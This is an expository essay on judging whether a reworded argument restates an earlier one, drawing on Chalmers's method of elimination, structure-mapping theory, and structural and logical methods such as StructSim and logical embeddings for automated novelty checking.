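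An unrestricted dictionary can also turn Singer's strong principle into the moderate one, by pairing "comparable moral importance" with "morally significant" and "bad" with "very bad". Replacing God with an ideal observer likewise turns one dilemma into the other. Teitel (2021), in *What Theoretical Equivalence Could Not Be*, questions whether formal criteria show anything beyond pure mathematics. As *Equivalence and Convention* summarizes his objection, people can use almost any symbols to represent the world as being almost any way. A mapping between two sets of symbols therefore can't settle what either theory claims. Whether a reworded argument is the same argument depends on whether each dictionary entry preserves meaning, which logic alone doesn't determine.

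Theories also differ from arguments in that they don't specify which statements support which others. Singer argues from his principle to a duty to give. Another author might assume the duty and state Singer's premises alongside it. Both authors accept the same statements, so their texts contain the same theory, but the second author gives no argument for the duty.

### The same pattern

Singer's reasoning fits the pattern "If P, then Q; P; therefore Q", which logicians call modus ponens, where P is his premises taken together and Q is his conclusion. So does "If it is raining, the match is off; it is raining; therefore the match is off", along with countless other arguments on unrelated subjects. If sharing this pattern were enough to make two arguments the same, later authors would have almost nothing left to discover.

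More detailed patterns are more informative because fewer arguments fit them. For example, far fewer arguments fit Walden's general version of the *Euthyphro* question, but those that do may still be only structural analogues. Structure-mapping theory, a psychological account of analogy, offers one way to measure how much structure two texts share.

### The method of elimination

In *Verbal Disputes*, Chalmers describes a procedure that can test whether a dictionary entry preserves meaning. He designed it for disputes in which people may agree on the facts and disagree only about words. In an example from William James, a man circles a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the tree between them, and people disagree about whether the man goes round the squirrel. Once they separate two senses of "go round", they have nothing left to argue about.

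The method has three steps:

1. Bar the contested term and its synonyms.
2. Look for a statement in the remaining vocabulary on which the parties still disagree, and which is part of the original dispute. Roughly, reasonable parties who settled this statement either way would also settle the original one.
3. If there is such a statement, the dispute is at least partly about the facts. If there is none, the dispute is verbal, unless the language has run out of words in which to state it.

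Chalmers also uses the method to clarify a claim that only one person makes, so it does not require a dispute. To test a restatement, we can treat the two texts as the two parties and check whether either supports a claim, stated in neutral words, that the other does not. The table applies this test to the administrative rewording.

| Barred term | Neutral restatement | Difference from Singer |
|---|---|---|
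| "Adverse outcomes" | Suffering and death from lack of food, shelter and medical care, which are bad | None |
| "High-income jurisdictions" | Rich countries | None |
| "Discretionary balances" | Money that households do not need for necessities | None, if this includes what they now spend on luxuries |
| "Obliged" and "non-compliance" | They ought to give, and it is wrong not to | None, if the duty is moral |

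The last two rows depend on how the reader interprets the words. If "balances" meant only savings, a family that spent its whole income on luxuries would owe nothing, while Singer would still expect it to give. Chalmers suggests subscripts for ambiguous terms, so obliged₁ can mean required by law and obliged₂ required by morality. Singer's claim concerns obliged₂. The administrative principle applies "whether or not a statute so provides", so it can't concern obliged₁. If "balances" covers more than savings and the principle concerns obliged₂, no difference remains and the text restates Singer's argument.

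The method also correctly distinguishes Singer's two principles. Even with the phrases "comparable moral importance" and "morally significant" barred, the principles differ on whether the woman with savings for her daughter's university course must give them away. But both principles require a passer-by to save a drowning child even if their clothes get muddy, so someone who tested only that case would find no difference. This dependence on the choice of case is one reason to treat the method as a heuristic, as Chalmers does, rather than a mechanical test.

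Even if we state the two dilemmas without the terms "God" and "ideal observer", Adams's question about what a merely hypothetical judge would favour remains. The dispute over whether the dilemmas are the same argument is therefore not just about words.

### When a term cannot be eliminated

The neutral restatement of "obliged" still contains "ought" and "wrong". Without any moral terms, it could include only facts about aid, income and suffering, and the administrative text and Singer's essay agree on those. That agreement would not show that the two arguments are the same, because this test would also find no difference between a Kantian and a consequentialist who agree on every non-moral fact about an act but disagree about whether it is right.

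Chalmers thinks that a moral dispute can still be real when the two sides have no more basic terms in which to clarify it. He calls this vocabulary exhaustion and suggests that it happens with "bedrock" concepts. His candidates include consciousness, existence and certain moral uses of "ought". For most terms, a similar role in reasoning suggests a similar meaning. Chalmers argues that this inference fails for bedrock terms, so even a translation that preserves every inference does not prove that two authors mean the same thing by "ought".

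Other philosophers would deny that "ought" is bedrock. Some moral subjectivists may hold that a moral dispute between two people who agree on all the non-moral facts is verbal, because they are only talking about different people's preferences. A holist may think that each term helps to clarify the others and that none is the natural place to stop. Chalmers admits he has no conclusive argument against this view.

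We can compare the two arguments without settling what "ought" means in each, as long as we state our assumption. The administrative text restates Singer's argument if both use "ought" for the same kind of moral duty. The clause about statutes and the contrast between duty and charity suggest that they do, but neither proves it.

### What a restatement can add

If two arguments no longer differ once the contested terms are removed, there is a good case that the later one adds nothing. Chalmers holds that once people agree on everything they can state without the contested term, the choice of label matters only to someone interested in language. New labels can also make earlier work harder to find. A reader who knew Singer's argument only in administrative terms would have trouble finding Arthur's objection or Singer's reply, and might spend years rediscovering both.

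But Chalmers also notes that people are not ideal reasoners, and their terms affect which questions they can easily raise and which inferences come naturally. Wording can change beliefs too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people are more inclined to expect a good outcome when they read that they have a 40% chance of getting a job than a 60% chance of not getting it.

A stronger example comes from physics. Newton's mechanics derives the motion of bodies from the forces on them. In 1788 Joseph-Louis Lagrange derived the same motions, in standard cases, from a single function related to energy. Whether this was a new theory or a restatement of Newton's depends on what one counts as a theory's content. Either way, Lagrange's methods make some problems easier to solve, and Weatherall considers them a novel contribution in that sense.

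A reworded argument can similarly help by exposing a hidden premise. Singer's readers assume he means a moral duty. An author who writes that households are "obliged" has to say whether the duty is also a legal one, which raises the question of whether the state should enforce it.

New vocabulary can also extend an argument's scope. The administrative principle applies to "any party", which could include a company. The composed text's conclusion covers only households, but another author could use the same principle to argue that companies owe aid. If nobody had argued this before, it would be a contribution and not just a restatement.

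Showing that two differently worded bodies of work are equivalent can be a result in itself. John von Neumann argued that two early forms of quantum theory, Schrödinger's wave mechanics and Heisenberg's matrix mechanics, were equivalent. In ethics, a philosopher who shows that the Euthyphro dilemma threatens ideal observer theory as well as divine command theory lets defenders of each theory borrow the other's replies. But readers benefit from such a link only if the author names both bodies of work. An administrative text that restates Singer's argument without mentioning him keeps its readers from finding half a century of objections to it.

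These benefits come from what an author does with the new wording. New names and a new order of presentation, such as those in the "resonance graph" proposal, are a contribution like Lagrange's only if they make some problem easier to solve.

### Credit, redundancy and progress

The right criterion for whether two arguments are the same depends on why someone is comparing them. Someone assigning credit asks whether a later author should acknowledge an earlier one. An editor worried about redundancy asks whether readers of the earlier text would learn anything from the later one. A historian of the field may care more about whether the later text let people answer a question or solve a problem that they couldn't before.

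| Later text | Credit | Redundancy | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrative rewording | Owed to Singer | Gives his readers no new reason to donate | None, unless the author uses the wording to draw a new conclusion |
| A paper defending only the moderate principle | Owed to Singer, who stated it | Redundant if it repeats his case, but not a repeat of the strong argument | Possible, if it shows how much the weaker premise requires |
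| The dilemma about ideal observers | Owed to Plato for the pattern | Not redundant for readers who know only the dilemma about the gods | Depends on whether the charge of arbitrariness carries over |

A reviewer deciding whether an author should credit an earlier text should use a loose criterion of sameness, because an author can owe credit for an argument's pattern alone. To decide whether a paper is redundant, the reviewer needs a translation between the two arguments that preserves meaning, and can check doubtful words by the method of elimination. To decide whether the paper makes progress, the reviewer has to compare what each text allows its readers to do, which none of the criteria of sameness measures. A report that an argument already exists should therefore state both the criterion and the purpose. For example, the dilemma about ideal observers may resemble Plato's argument closely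 enough that the paper should cite him, but the resemblance could still be a poor reason to reject the paper.

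## Comparing arguments by their structure

A checker that compares whole texts can easily miss a match when two arguments use different vocabulary. A checker could instead break each argument into premises and a conclusion, and compare how these are related. Psychologists who study analogy have worked on a similar problem, because the two sides of an analogy may have little in common except how their parts are related.

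### Relations and objects

In *Structure-Mapping*, Gentner (1983) describes an analogy as a mapping from one subject (the base) to another that it helps explain (the target). In her main example, the base is the solar system and the target is the hydrogen atom. The sun corresponds to the nucleus and a planet to the electron. Someone who understands the analogy concludes that the electron revolves around the nucleus, but not that the nucleus is yellow.

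An attribute, such as "yellow", describes one object, while a relation, such as "revolves around", connects two. According to Gentner, people drawing an analogy drop the attributes and try to keep the relations, especially those that belong to a connected system. In the analogy between the solar system and the atom, the sun is both hotter and more massive than a planet, but only the difference in mass carries over to the atom, because mass helps to explain the orbits and temperature does not.

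Some relations connect whole statements. One is causation, as when the sun's attraction causes the planets to revolve. Another is the support that premises give to a conclusion, so an argument is the kind of connected system the theory favours.

Gentner classifies comparisons by what the two sides share.

| Comparison | Shared attributes | Shared relations | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal similarity | Many | Many | Another star system is like ours |
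| Analogy | Few | Many | The atom is like the solar system |
| Mere appearance | Many | Few | A sunflower looks like the sun |
| Anomaly | Few | Few | Coffee is like the solar system |

In these terms, a restatement is a literal similarity hidden by different wording. The administrative rewording concerns the same households, money and deaths as Singer's essay, and relates them in the same way. The dilemma about the ideal observer is only analogous to the one about the gods. A checker that scored objects and relations separately could show a user which kind of match it had found, whereas a single cosine similarity combines both in one number.

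### Remembering a source without using it

In *Analogical Problem Solving*, Gick and Holyoak (1980) tested whether people notice a helpful analogy. Their participants had to work out how a doctor could destroy a stomach tumour with rays. Rays strong enough to kill the tumour would also destroy the healthy tissue in their path, and weaker rays would harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions at once.

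Some participants first read about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Mines on every road would destroy a large force but let small groups pass, so he divides his army into small groups and sends them along different roads to arrive at the same time. The story has the same structure as the solution but a different subject.

| Experiment | Condition | Share who found the solution |
|---|---|---|
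| II | No story | 8% of 50 |
| II | Story, with a hint that it might help | 76% of 47 |
| IV | Three memorised stories, with the hint | 92% (11 of 12) |
| IV | Three memorised stories, no hint | 20% (3 of 15) |
| V | One memorised story, before the hint | 43% of 37 |
| V | The same people, after the hint | 76% of 37 |

People given the hint were not told how the story corresponded to the problem or, in experiment IV, which of the three stories was relevant. People without the hint still remembered the story, recalling about 34 of its 43 statements, compared with 32 for those with the hint. They could have used it, but most did not notice that it was relevant.

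The groups in experiment IV were small, and all the experiments used the same medical problem. Even so, the pattern resembles Gupta and Pruthi's results for language models. For both people and models, comparing two texts was easier than finding the right text to compare.

### A cheap filter before the structural match

*MAC/FAC* (Forbus, Gentner and Law, 1994) presents a computer model of how people are reminded of earlier situations. It draws on experiments in which people read a set of stories and, about a week later, read new ones and wrote down which of the earlier stories came to mind. Surface similarity best predicted which stories people remembered, while structural similarity best predicted which pairs they judged sound, meaning that conclusions about one story would carry over to the other.

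The name stands for "many are called but few are chosen". In the first stage, the model reduces each description in memory to a list of numbers that doesn't record how the description's parts are connected. It quickly compares these lists with the one for the new situation and keeps only the items that score within 10% of the best.

In the second stage, a program called the structure-mapping engine compares the new situation with each remaining item. It pairs statements that contain the same relation, then pairs the things those relations connect. It combines these pairs into an overall match in which each element has at most one counterpart. Pairs that belong to a larger system of matching relations score higher. Finally, the program finds statements about the item that are connected to the match but have no counterpart in the new situation, and carries them over as candidate inferences,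 which may be false.

The second stage cannot recover an item that the first has dropped. Suppose the best item scores 0.90 in the first stage, so the cutoff is 0.81. A source that scores 0.60 never reaches the structure-mapping engine, even if its structure matches perfectly. Forbus and colleagues acknowledge that matching the structure of every item in memory would be more accurate, but considered it too slow.

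They also wanted the model to make the same mistakes as people, which a novelty checker has no reason to do. Yet most checkers have a similar design, with a fast search followed by a careful comparison. The search probably causes most of the misses in Gupta and Pruthi's test, so adding structural matching only to the comparison step would not fix most of them. The search would need to use structure too, which is practical only if a system can compute and store that structure in advance.

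### StructSim step by step

*StructSim* (Yang, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that compares product ideas by their structure to measure how much the ideas in a large set differ from one another.

1. A language model, GPT-5.5, divides each idea into core and supporting parts. In one idea for cleaning laundry with less water, ultrasound makes tiny bubbles vibrate and shake dirt loose, and blown air then dries the fabric. The cleaning part is core and the drying part is supporting.
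2. The model describes each part at three levels. The purpose is what the part achieves (dislodging dirt), the mechanism is how it works (ultrasonic vibration), and the implementation is the concrete means (microbubbles).
3. An embedding model turns each of these short descriptions into a vector. StructSim then groups similar descriptions into shared concepts, separately for each level.
4. StructSim assigns each description to its three nearest concepts, with weights proportional to exp(cosine similarity / 0.05). If the similarities are 0.80, 0.75 and 0.70, the weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Two descriptions in different words can therefore match if they belong to the same concepts.
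5. To compare two ideas, StructSim finds the best match in the second idea for each description in the first, then does the same in reverse and averages the results. The core purpose and core mechanism count 1.25 times as much as other items.

The final score combines the three levels and the links between them:

S = 0.2 Sₚ + 0.4 Sₘ + 0.3 Sᵢ + 0.1 Sₑ

Here Sₚ, Sₘ and Sᵢ measure how similar the two ideas are in their purposes, mechanisms and implementations. Sₑ measures the extent to which the two ideas connect the same purposes to the same mechanisms, and the same mechanisms to the same implementations.

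The weights favour mechanisms only slightly over implementations. If two ideas score 0.9 for purpose, 0.9 for mechanism, 0.2 for implementation and 0.3 for link, the total is 0.63. Swapping the mechanism and implementation scores lowers it to 0.56.

StructSim needs the language model only once per idea. Every later comparison is arithmetic on stored numbers, so in principle a search engine could use the same method to find candidates.

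### How well StructSim matched engineers' judgements

Yang and colleagues tested the method on four design problems, including a measuring cup for blind people and a portable exercise device for travellers. Twelve people with engineering experience, three per problem, each saw 60 sets of three ideas. Each set contained a source idea and two variants, and the participants chose the variant more similar to the source or answered that neither was more similar.

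In 233 sets, a majority chose one of the variants. StructSim matched the majority's choice in 87.1% of these sets, compared with 56.2% for the best embedding method and 50% for random guessing.

The results differ greatly between types of comparison, which the overall figures don't show. The next table covers the 212 sets in which the majority also chose the variant that Yang and colleagues designed to be more similar. Its embeddings represent the whole text of each idea.

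| More similar variant | Less similar variant | Sets | StructSim | Embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same core mechanism, different supporting parts | Different core mechanism, same supporting parts | 33 | 97% | 79% |
| Same core mechanism, different implementation | Different core mechanism, same implementation | 31 | 94% | 81% |
| Same core mechanism, different implementation | Both different | 36 | 92% | 94% |
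| Same core mechanism and implementation | Both different | 40 | 85% | 60% |
| Same core mechanism and supporting parts | Same core mechanism, different supporting parts | 37 | 81% | 5% |
| Same core mechanism and implementation | Same core mechanism, different implementation | 35 | 69% | 3% |

Embeddings were right about 80% of the time on the first two types, even though these set the core mechanism against more superficial features and should be the hardest for embeddings. On the third type, they did slightly better than StructSim. On the last two types, however, they picked the wrong variant in 69 of 72 sets, whereas a method that could not detect the difference would have been right about half the time.

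The wording of the variants is a more likely explanation for scores so far below chance than Yang and colleagues' conclusion that embeddings miss differences in a single part of an idea. Another language model, Opus 4.8, wrote the variants in pairs, with instructions to use very different vocabulary for the variant that kept the implementation or supporting parts and to echo the source's wording in the variant that changed them. In the last three rows, the correct variant is therefore the reworded one and the incorrect variant echoes the source. The reverse is true in the first two rows. In the third row, both variants change the implementation, so both echo the source.

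| Variant that echoes the source | Sets | StructSim | Embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the correct one | 64 | 95% | 80% |
| Both | 36 | 92% | 94% |
| Only the incorrect one | 112 | 79% | 24% |

These totals combine the published results for the six types, which also differ in ways other than wording. Yang and colleagues do not report how closely the model followed the instructions on vocabulary. Still, the pattern suggests that StructSim's main advantage is its resistance to misleading wording, which is necessary when searching for restatements. Its advantage on ordinary ideas could be much smaller.

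The test was also easier than a literature search, because StructSim only had to choose between two short variants rather than find a source among millions of papers. Language models wrote all the ideas and variants, and none of them was an argument.

In a separate comparison, Yang and colleagues had GPT-5.5 choose the most novel ideas from those that StructSim and the embeddings had already selected. Engineers rated the novelty of the model's choices at 2.86 to 2.94 out of 5 on average, and StructSim's own choices at 3.21. With 40 ideas in each group, this difference could be due to chance. A language model may therefore judge novelty about as well without the stored structure, but it has to make a new judgement for every comparison.

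### From product ideas to arguments

An argument divides naturally into premises and a conclusion, linked by relations of support, rather than into purpose, mechanism and implementation. Researchers in argument mining try to extract these parts and relations automatically. *ArgBench* (2026), a benchmark for language models, describes the usual steps. A system finds the passages that form parts of an argument and classifies each one, for example as a claim or a premise. It then identifies which parts are related and whether one supports or attacks the other. The result is an argument graph, in which the statements are nodes and the relations are links.

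The links between the parts of an argument are harder to extract than the parts themselves. In *Argument Mining as a Text-to-Text Generation Task* (2026), the best version of FLAN-T5, a model trained for the task, had an F1 of 80 on parts and 61 on links. GPT-4-turbo, a 2023 model, scored 56 and 28 with 20 examples in its prompt.

Newer models probably do better. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2026) covers models up to GPT-5.2 and reports that the GPT family did better than Llama and DeepSeek. *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation* (2026) reports that, on 481 pairs of arguments from the European Parliament, large reasoning models with no training for the task classified support and attack better than smaller models trained on other data. This is encouraging for philosophy, where labelled examples are likely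 to be scarce.

Errors compound when a match depends on the whole graph. Singer's argument needs at least three links, one from each premise to the conclusion. Suppose a system recovers each link 61% of the time (a loose reading of an F1 of 61) and its errors are independent. It would recover all three links in 23% of texts, and would do so in both the source and its restatement only 5% of the time. A checker would therefore have to accept partial matches, as StructSim and the structure-mapping engine do.

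Researchers have built systems that convert whole texts into argument graphs since at least 2020 (*Towards an Argument Mining Pipeline Transforming Texts to Argument Graphs*). *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining* (2026) describes a system that puts the main claim at the root of the graph, attaches other claims directly to it, and places premises below those claims.

A search over arguments stored as a graph may still not compare their structure. *PAKT* (2024) describes a database of arguments from debates, labelled with the values and concepts they involve. A user can ask for arguments similar to a given one that appeal to a different value. But the search measures similarity by sentence embeddings or shared concepts, so a reworded argument could still rank low.

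Another approach is to label arguments by type. The philosopher Douglas Walton catalogued common patterns of reasoning, called argumentation schemes, and gave each a set of critical questions. In an argument from expert opinion, an expert's assertion is a reason to believe a claim, and one critical question is whether other experts agree. A scheme label does not depend on the argument's vocabulary, so a search could use it to find candidates that share few words with the query. But many unrelated arguments have the same label, and Singer's strong and moderate arguments would share one too, so schemes can help narrow a search but cannot identify a source by themselves.

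### The examples as graphs

The graphs of Singer's essay and the administrative rewording each have three premises that jointly support a conclusion, and a reader can match the two completely. Singer's rich people correspond to households in high-income jurisdictions, and his "ought" corresponds to "obliged". The objects, relations and support links are all the same, so the pair counts as literal similarity in Gentner's sense.

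The arguments from Singer's strong and moderate principles also have the same support links. They differ mainly in one node, where the moderate principle excuses anyone who would have to give up something morally significant. This difference does not change the graph's shape, so whether the checker detects it depends on how it compares individual statements.

If a structural matcher uses embeddings to compare statements, it can rank the pairs in the wrong order. Suppose each statement in the administrative rewording has a similarity of 0.80 to its counterpart in Singer's essay, while the nearly identical statements of the strong and moderate arguments average 0.95. Because all the support links match in both pairs, the two different arguments score higher than the essay and its restatement. Structural matching can put both pairs among the candidates, but telling them apart requires comparing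 what the premises imply.

The dilemma about God and the one about the ideal observer have a richer structure.

| Element | Divine command theory | Ideal observer theory |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | God | An ideal observer |
| What the judge does | Commands the act | Would approve of the act |
| First option | The act is right because God commands it | The act is right because the observer would approve of it |
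| Problem with it | A command to be cruel would have made cruelty a duty | Rightness depends on whatever the observer happens to favour |
| Second option | God commands the act because it is right | The observer would approve of the act because it is right |
| Problem with it | The act would be right without the command | The approval does not explain what makes the act right |

"Because" connects whole statements, and the two options reverse its direction. A method that recorded only which statements occur together would miss this reversal. The structure-mapping engine can represent it, but in its basic form the engine pairs only identical relations. It would not match "commands" with "would approve of" unless it had a broader category that covers both, such as "favours".

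Robert Adams's doubt about what a merely hypothetical judge would favour concerns the first option's problem, the charge of arbitrariness. A structural matcher could still pair the two versions of this charge, or transfer the one about God to the observer as a candidate inference. Either way, a reader would have to check whether the charge applies to the observer. A useful report would therefore show this correspondence separately from the rest and leave open whether the two dilemmas are the same argument.

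### Keeping the author's words

Extracting an argument from a paper does not necessarily remove the author's vocabulary. *Towards Full-Text Scholarly Argument Mining using Entity-Anchored Claim Extraction* (2026) describes a system that finds claims in papers and divides each into a subject, a predicate and an object. Given the administrative rewording, the system might produce the subject "households", the predicate "are obliged to transfer" and the object "discretionary balances". All the labels in the resulting graph would still come from public administration.

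Language models were much better at finding claims than at dividing them into subjects, predicates and objects. A combination of three models found claims with an F1 of 0.864, while the best model at dividing them scored 0.79 on subjects, 0.60 on predicates and 0.55 on objects. Errors in predicates matter most for structural matching, which depends on the relations that predicates express.

StructSim's prompt goes further in removing the author's words. The model must state each mechanism in a concrete form and in an abstract one that replaces concrete nouns with general roles such as "agent" or "medium". It must also paraphrase the idea and check that it would extract the same parts from the paraphrase. For both Singer's principle and its administrative version, the abstract form might be "an agent that can prevent a harm with a smaller sacrifice must do so".

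However, the moderate principle might be reduced to the same sentence, since "smaller cost" leaves open whether the cost may be morally significant. An extractor would have to replace the vocabulary while keeping every qualification. Yang and colleagues leave it to future work to test whether the extracted structure stays the same across models and prompts.

### Matching one statement with another

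Even with a perfect graph, a checker must still decide whether two nodes mean the same thing, and StructSim uses embeddings for that. Gentner identified a related difficulty in 1983. If the relations in an analogy need only be similar, not identical, a theory of analogy must explain what makes them similar. If the explanation is that they have similar components, the theory must then explain what makes those components similar, and so on without end. She avoided this regress by assuming that similar relations share some identical components. Forbus and colleagues give the example of "bestow" and "bequeath", which both contain the idea of giving.

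Their program starts from descriptions that already use such a standard vocabulary. Ordinary philosophical prose does not use one, so a checker would have to translate it first or accept approximate matches. Approximate matching caused many of StructSim's errors in the last row of the table, where only the implementation differed. Yang and colleagues found that StructSim often grouped the implementations of all three ideas under one concept, so it could not tell them apart. StructSim could group "comparable moral importance" with "morally significant" in the same way.

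StructSim's results show that embeddings work better on extracted parts than on whole texts. Using the same embedding model as the baseline, it chose correctly in 79% of the sets where the correct variant was reworded, against 24% for the baseline. It is less clear how much of this gain comes from structure, because GPT-5.5 also rewrote each idea in more general terms, and that alone may have removed much of the misleading vocabulary. Embedding the rewritten text without a graph would help separate the two effects.

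### Premises that nobody states

Authors often leave out premises they expect readers to supply. Plenz, Opitz and colleagues (2023) observe in *Similarity-weighted Construction of Contextualized Commonsense Knowledge Graphs for Knowledge-intense Argumentation Tasks* that arguments often do not make clear how the conclusion follows from the premises. Two careful readers can supply different premises and so draw different graphs of the same text.

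Singer states that distance makes no moral difference. The administrative rewording only implies this, by applying its principle to "any party". One reader might give distance its own node in Singer's graph and omit it from the other graph, while another might treat it as part of the principle in both.

Added premises can change the score substantially. Suppose two graphs represent the same argument, one with three premises and the other with those three plus two that a reader supplied. All three premises in the first graph have a match, but only three of the five in the second do. If unmatched premises count as zero, StructSim's method of averaging in both directions lowers the score from 1 to 0.8.

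Plenz and colleagues fill such gaps with chains of everyday facts from a large database, choosing facts that connect the premise to the conclusion and resemble the argument's text. This could make missing steps explicit, but the method might choose different facts for the same argument when it is written in administrative rather than moral language. A checker could instead generate several reconstructions of each argument and keep the best match. It would then depend less on one reading, but unrelated arguments would have more chances to match by accident.

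### The cost of indexing a literature

Searching by structure requires first extracting the arguments from every paper in the collection. *Towards Full-Text Scholarly Argument Mining using Entity-Anchored Claim Extraction* describes a system that found 1,487 claims in the 9,073 sentences of 50 papers, or about 30 per paper. At that rate, the 45 million papers that OpenScholar covers would contain about 1.3 billion claims, more than five times the number of passages it now indexes.

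The price depends on the model. If a model cost $1 per million tokens and needed 10,000 tokens to read a paper and write out its arguments, each paper would cost one cent and the whole collection $450,000. A smaller model could reduce the cost of finding claims. In the same work, a model with 0.4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) found claims about as well as a combination of three models with 24 to 31 billion parameters each, but it did not extract the support links.

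Grouping the claims into shared concepts may be harder than paying for the extraction. StructSim sets its grouping threshold from the distances between all pairs of items at a given level. This is easy for the 220 ideas in each of its test collections, but 1.3 billion claims form about 900 quadrillion pairs, so a larger system would have to work from a sample. The threshold would also need to change, because StructSim sets it to include the closest 5% of pairs. Among ideas for a single design problem, those pairs may be close variants, but in a whole literature they would include many pairs of claims that have only their field in common.

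A cheaper option is to run an ordinary search first and extract arguments only from the results. At one cent per paper, 1,000 candidates would cost $10 per check, but the checker would miss any source the search didn't return, as in MAC/FAC. Indexing a single field avoids this. Processing 100,000 philosophy papers would cost about $1,000 at the same rate, and a checker could then compare a new argument with all of them, including those that share none of its vocabulary.

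## Translating arguments into a shared formal language

A structural matcher still has to determine whether two premises make the same claim, and embeddings can miss differences like that between "comparable moral importance" and "morally significant". One proposed remedy is to translate every argument into the same formal language and compare the translations. A formal language has exact rules for what follows from what, so the comparison itself does not depend on the authors' vocabulary. If every wording of an argument produced the same translation, a checker could look up that translation in an index instead of searching by topic or wording.

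### Arguments as sets of formulas

*Logical Embeddings for Argument Analysis* (Heldring and Torres, 2026) develops this idea from definitions by Leila Amgoud and Victor David. It uses propositional logic, in which a letter stands for a whole statement and the symbols ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and → (if … then) combine statements into formulas.

An argument is a pair (Φ, φ), where Φ is a finite set of premises and φ is the conclusion. The conclusion must follow from the premises, the premises must not contradict one another, and every premise must be needed to reach the conclusion. Two formulas are equivalent if each follows from the other. Two arguments are equivalent if their conclusions are equivalent and each premise in either argument is equivalent to a premise in the other.

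Partial matches receive a score between 0 and 1:

sim = σ · (premise overlap) + (1 − σ) · (conclusion overlap)

The premise overlap is the number of premises the two arguments share divided by the number of distinct premises across both, counting equivalent premises once. The conclusion overlap is the same ratio for the logical consequences of the two conclusions. The weight σ lies between 0 and 1.

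Every formula has infinitely many consequences, so the measure counts equivalent formulas as one and uses only the letters on which the conclusion depends. The conclusion p ∧ q then has four consequences: p, q, p ∨ q and p ∧ q. The conclusion p has only itself, so the two conclusions share one consequence out of four.

Amgoud and David's work implies that the score is 1 exactly when the arguments are equivalent. Heldring and Torres use this measure to derive a vector for each argument, which they call the argument's logical embedding. They prove that only equivalent arguments have the same vector, which is not guaranteed for ordinary text embeddings. However, the proof applies to formulas, and a novelty checker's input is prose.

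### Singer's argument in letters

A small dictionary is enough to encode both versions of Singer's argument.

| Letter | Statement |
|---|---|
| b | Suffering and death from lack of food, shelter and medical care are bad. |
| s | The strong principle |
| s′ | The moderate principle |
| c | People in rich countries ought to give away the money they spend on things they do not need. |

The strong argument has the premises {b, s, (b ∧ s) → c} and the conclusion c. The third premise represents Singer's factual claims about what the money could prevent. Without it, c would not follow, because b, s and c are unrelated statements in propositional logic. The moderate argument has the premises {b, s′, (b ∧ s′) → c} and the same conclusion.

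With σ = 0.5, a perfect translation of the administrative rewording scores 1 because it uses the same letters as Singer's strong argument. The moderate argument shares only b with the strong one, out of five distinct premises, so it scores 0.5 × 1/5 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.6.

Suppose the translator does not recognise the administrative principle about adverse outcomes as s and gives it a new letter. The rewording then also shares one premise out of five and scores 0.6. Other mistakes lower the score further.

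| Statements given a new letter | Shared premises | Score of the rewording |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 of 3 | 1 |
| s | 1 of 5 | 0.6 |
| b and s | 0 of 6 | 0.5 |
| c | 2 of 4 | 0.25 |
| b, s and c | 0 of 6 | 0 |

The moderate argument and a rewording with one unrecognised principle both score 0.6, so no cutoff can separate them. Paraphrase is still a problem because the translator has to recognise that two differently worded principles make the same claim, and assign them the same letter, before the logic can help.

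Matching statements across texts is especially hard for a translator that reads one text at a time, because the letter s may stand for different statements in different translations unless they share a dictionary of symbols. A translator that reads both texts together could match their statements, but only after the search had found the source.

The score also depends on how the translator divides the text. If one author states b and s in a single sentence, the premises become {b ∧ s, (b ∧ s) → c}. Only one of four distinct premises then matches, and the score falls from 1 to 0.625, although the reasoning is the same. Amgoud and David dealt with this in 2021 by splitting formulas into smaller clauses before comparing them, which restores the score to 1.

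The letter c also leaves out how much people must give. A translator could add a claim d, that they must give to the level of marginal utility, and write the strong argument's conclusion as c ∧ d. The strong and moderate arguments would then share one consequence out of four, and their score would drop from 0.6 to 0.225. Both encodings are reasonable, so a cutoff tuned on one translator's output may not suit another's.

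### From prose to a score

Heldring and Torres turn texts into scores with three components:

1. A language model extracts the conclusion of each text and then the premises.
2. A language model rewrites the conclusion in conjunctive normal form, a standard layout in which "and" joins a series of "or" statements. The program derives the consequences from this.
3. An entailment model judges whether one statement implies another. The program runs it in both directions and treats two statements as equivalent if both answers are yes.

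Two arguments about siblings illustrate the measure. The first has three premises: John is Susan's brother, Susan is shorter than all her brothers, and she is the only girl in the household. Its conclusion is that she is the shortest sibling. The second replaces the first premise with "Susan is John's sister" and adds two premises about blond hair. Its conclusion is that Susan is the shortest sibling and the only blond one. The arguments share three of five premises and one of four consequences. With σ = 0.5, they score 0.425.

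This calculation treats "John is Susan's brother" and "Susan is John's sister" as equivalent, but they are equivalent only if we already know that John is male and Susan is female. Propositional logic would represent them as two unrelated letters, so the arguments would share two of six premises and score about 0.29.

The entailment model can supply such background facts without stating them. Heldring and Torres encourage this in the published prompt by explaining that "ruler" and "king" may refer to the same person in a text about a monarchy. The program relies on a language model's judgement of whether two English sentences imply each other, and never translates the premises into logic.

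That flexibility should help with reworded arguments, but it can also lead the model to treat different claims as equivalent. In an example about vaccines, the model accepted that two claims imply each other: that forced vaccination violates personal convictions, and that respect for bodily autonomy is fundamental to personal freedom. Someone could accept the second claim and reject the first. A model this lenient might also judge Singer's two principles equivalent, which would raise the moderate argument's score to 1.

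Small errors accumulate when a program groups statements across a whole collection. If the model links A to B and B to C, the program must put A and C in the same group, even if they have little in common. Heldring and Torres found that most links fell into four very large groups, which they had to cut into pieces of at most 20 statements. A search index would need fixed groups like these. The main version of their method avoids fixed groups by deciding equivalence separately for each pair of arguments, but it loses the mathematical property that guarantees a logical embedding for every argument.

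### A test on 1,137 arguments

Heldring and Torres tested the method by sorting 1,137 short arguments about doping, vaccines and cryptocurrencies into two classes, apparently for and against. They trained five kinds of classifier on 70% of the arguments and tested them on the rest. The table gives the best F1 for each representation.

| Representation | Equivalence decided pair by pair | Fixed groups |
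|---|---|---|
| Logical embeddings | 0.884 | 0.853 |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | 0.872 | 0.871 |
| Both combined | 0.890 | 0.880 |

The 0.012 lead over the best text embedding could easily be due to chance, since the test set had only about 340 arguments. Heldring and Torres also chose the length of the logical embeddings to maximise F1, apparently on the same test arguments. With fixed groups, the text embedding did better.

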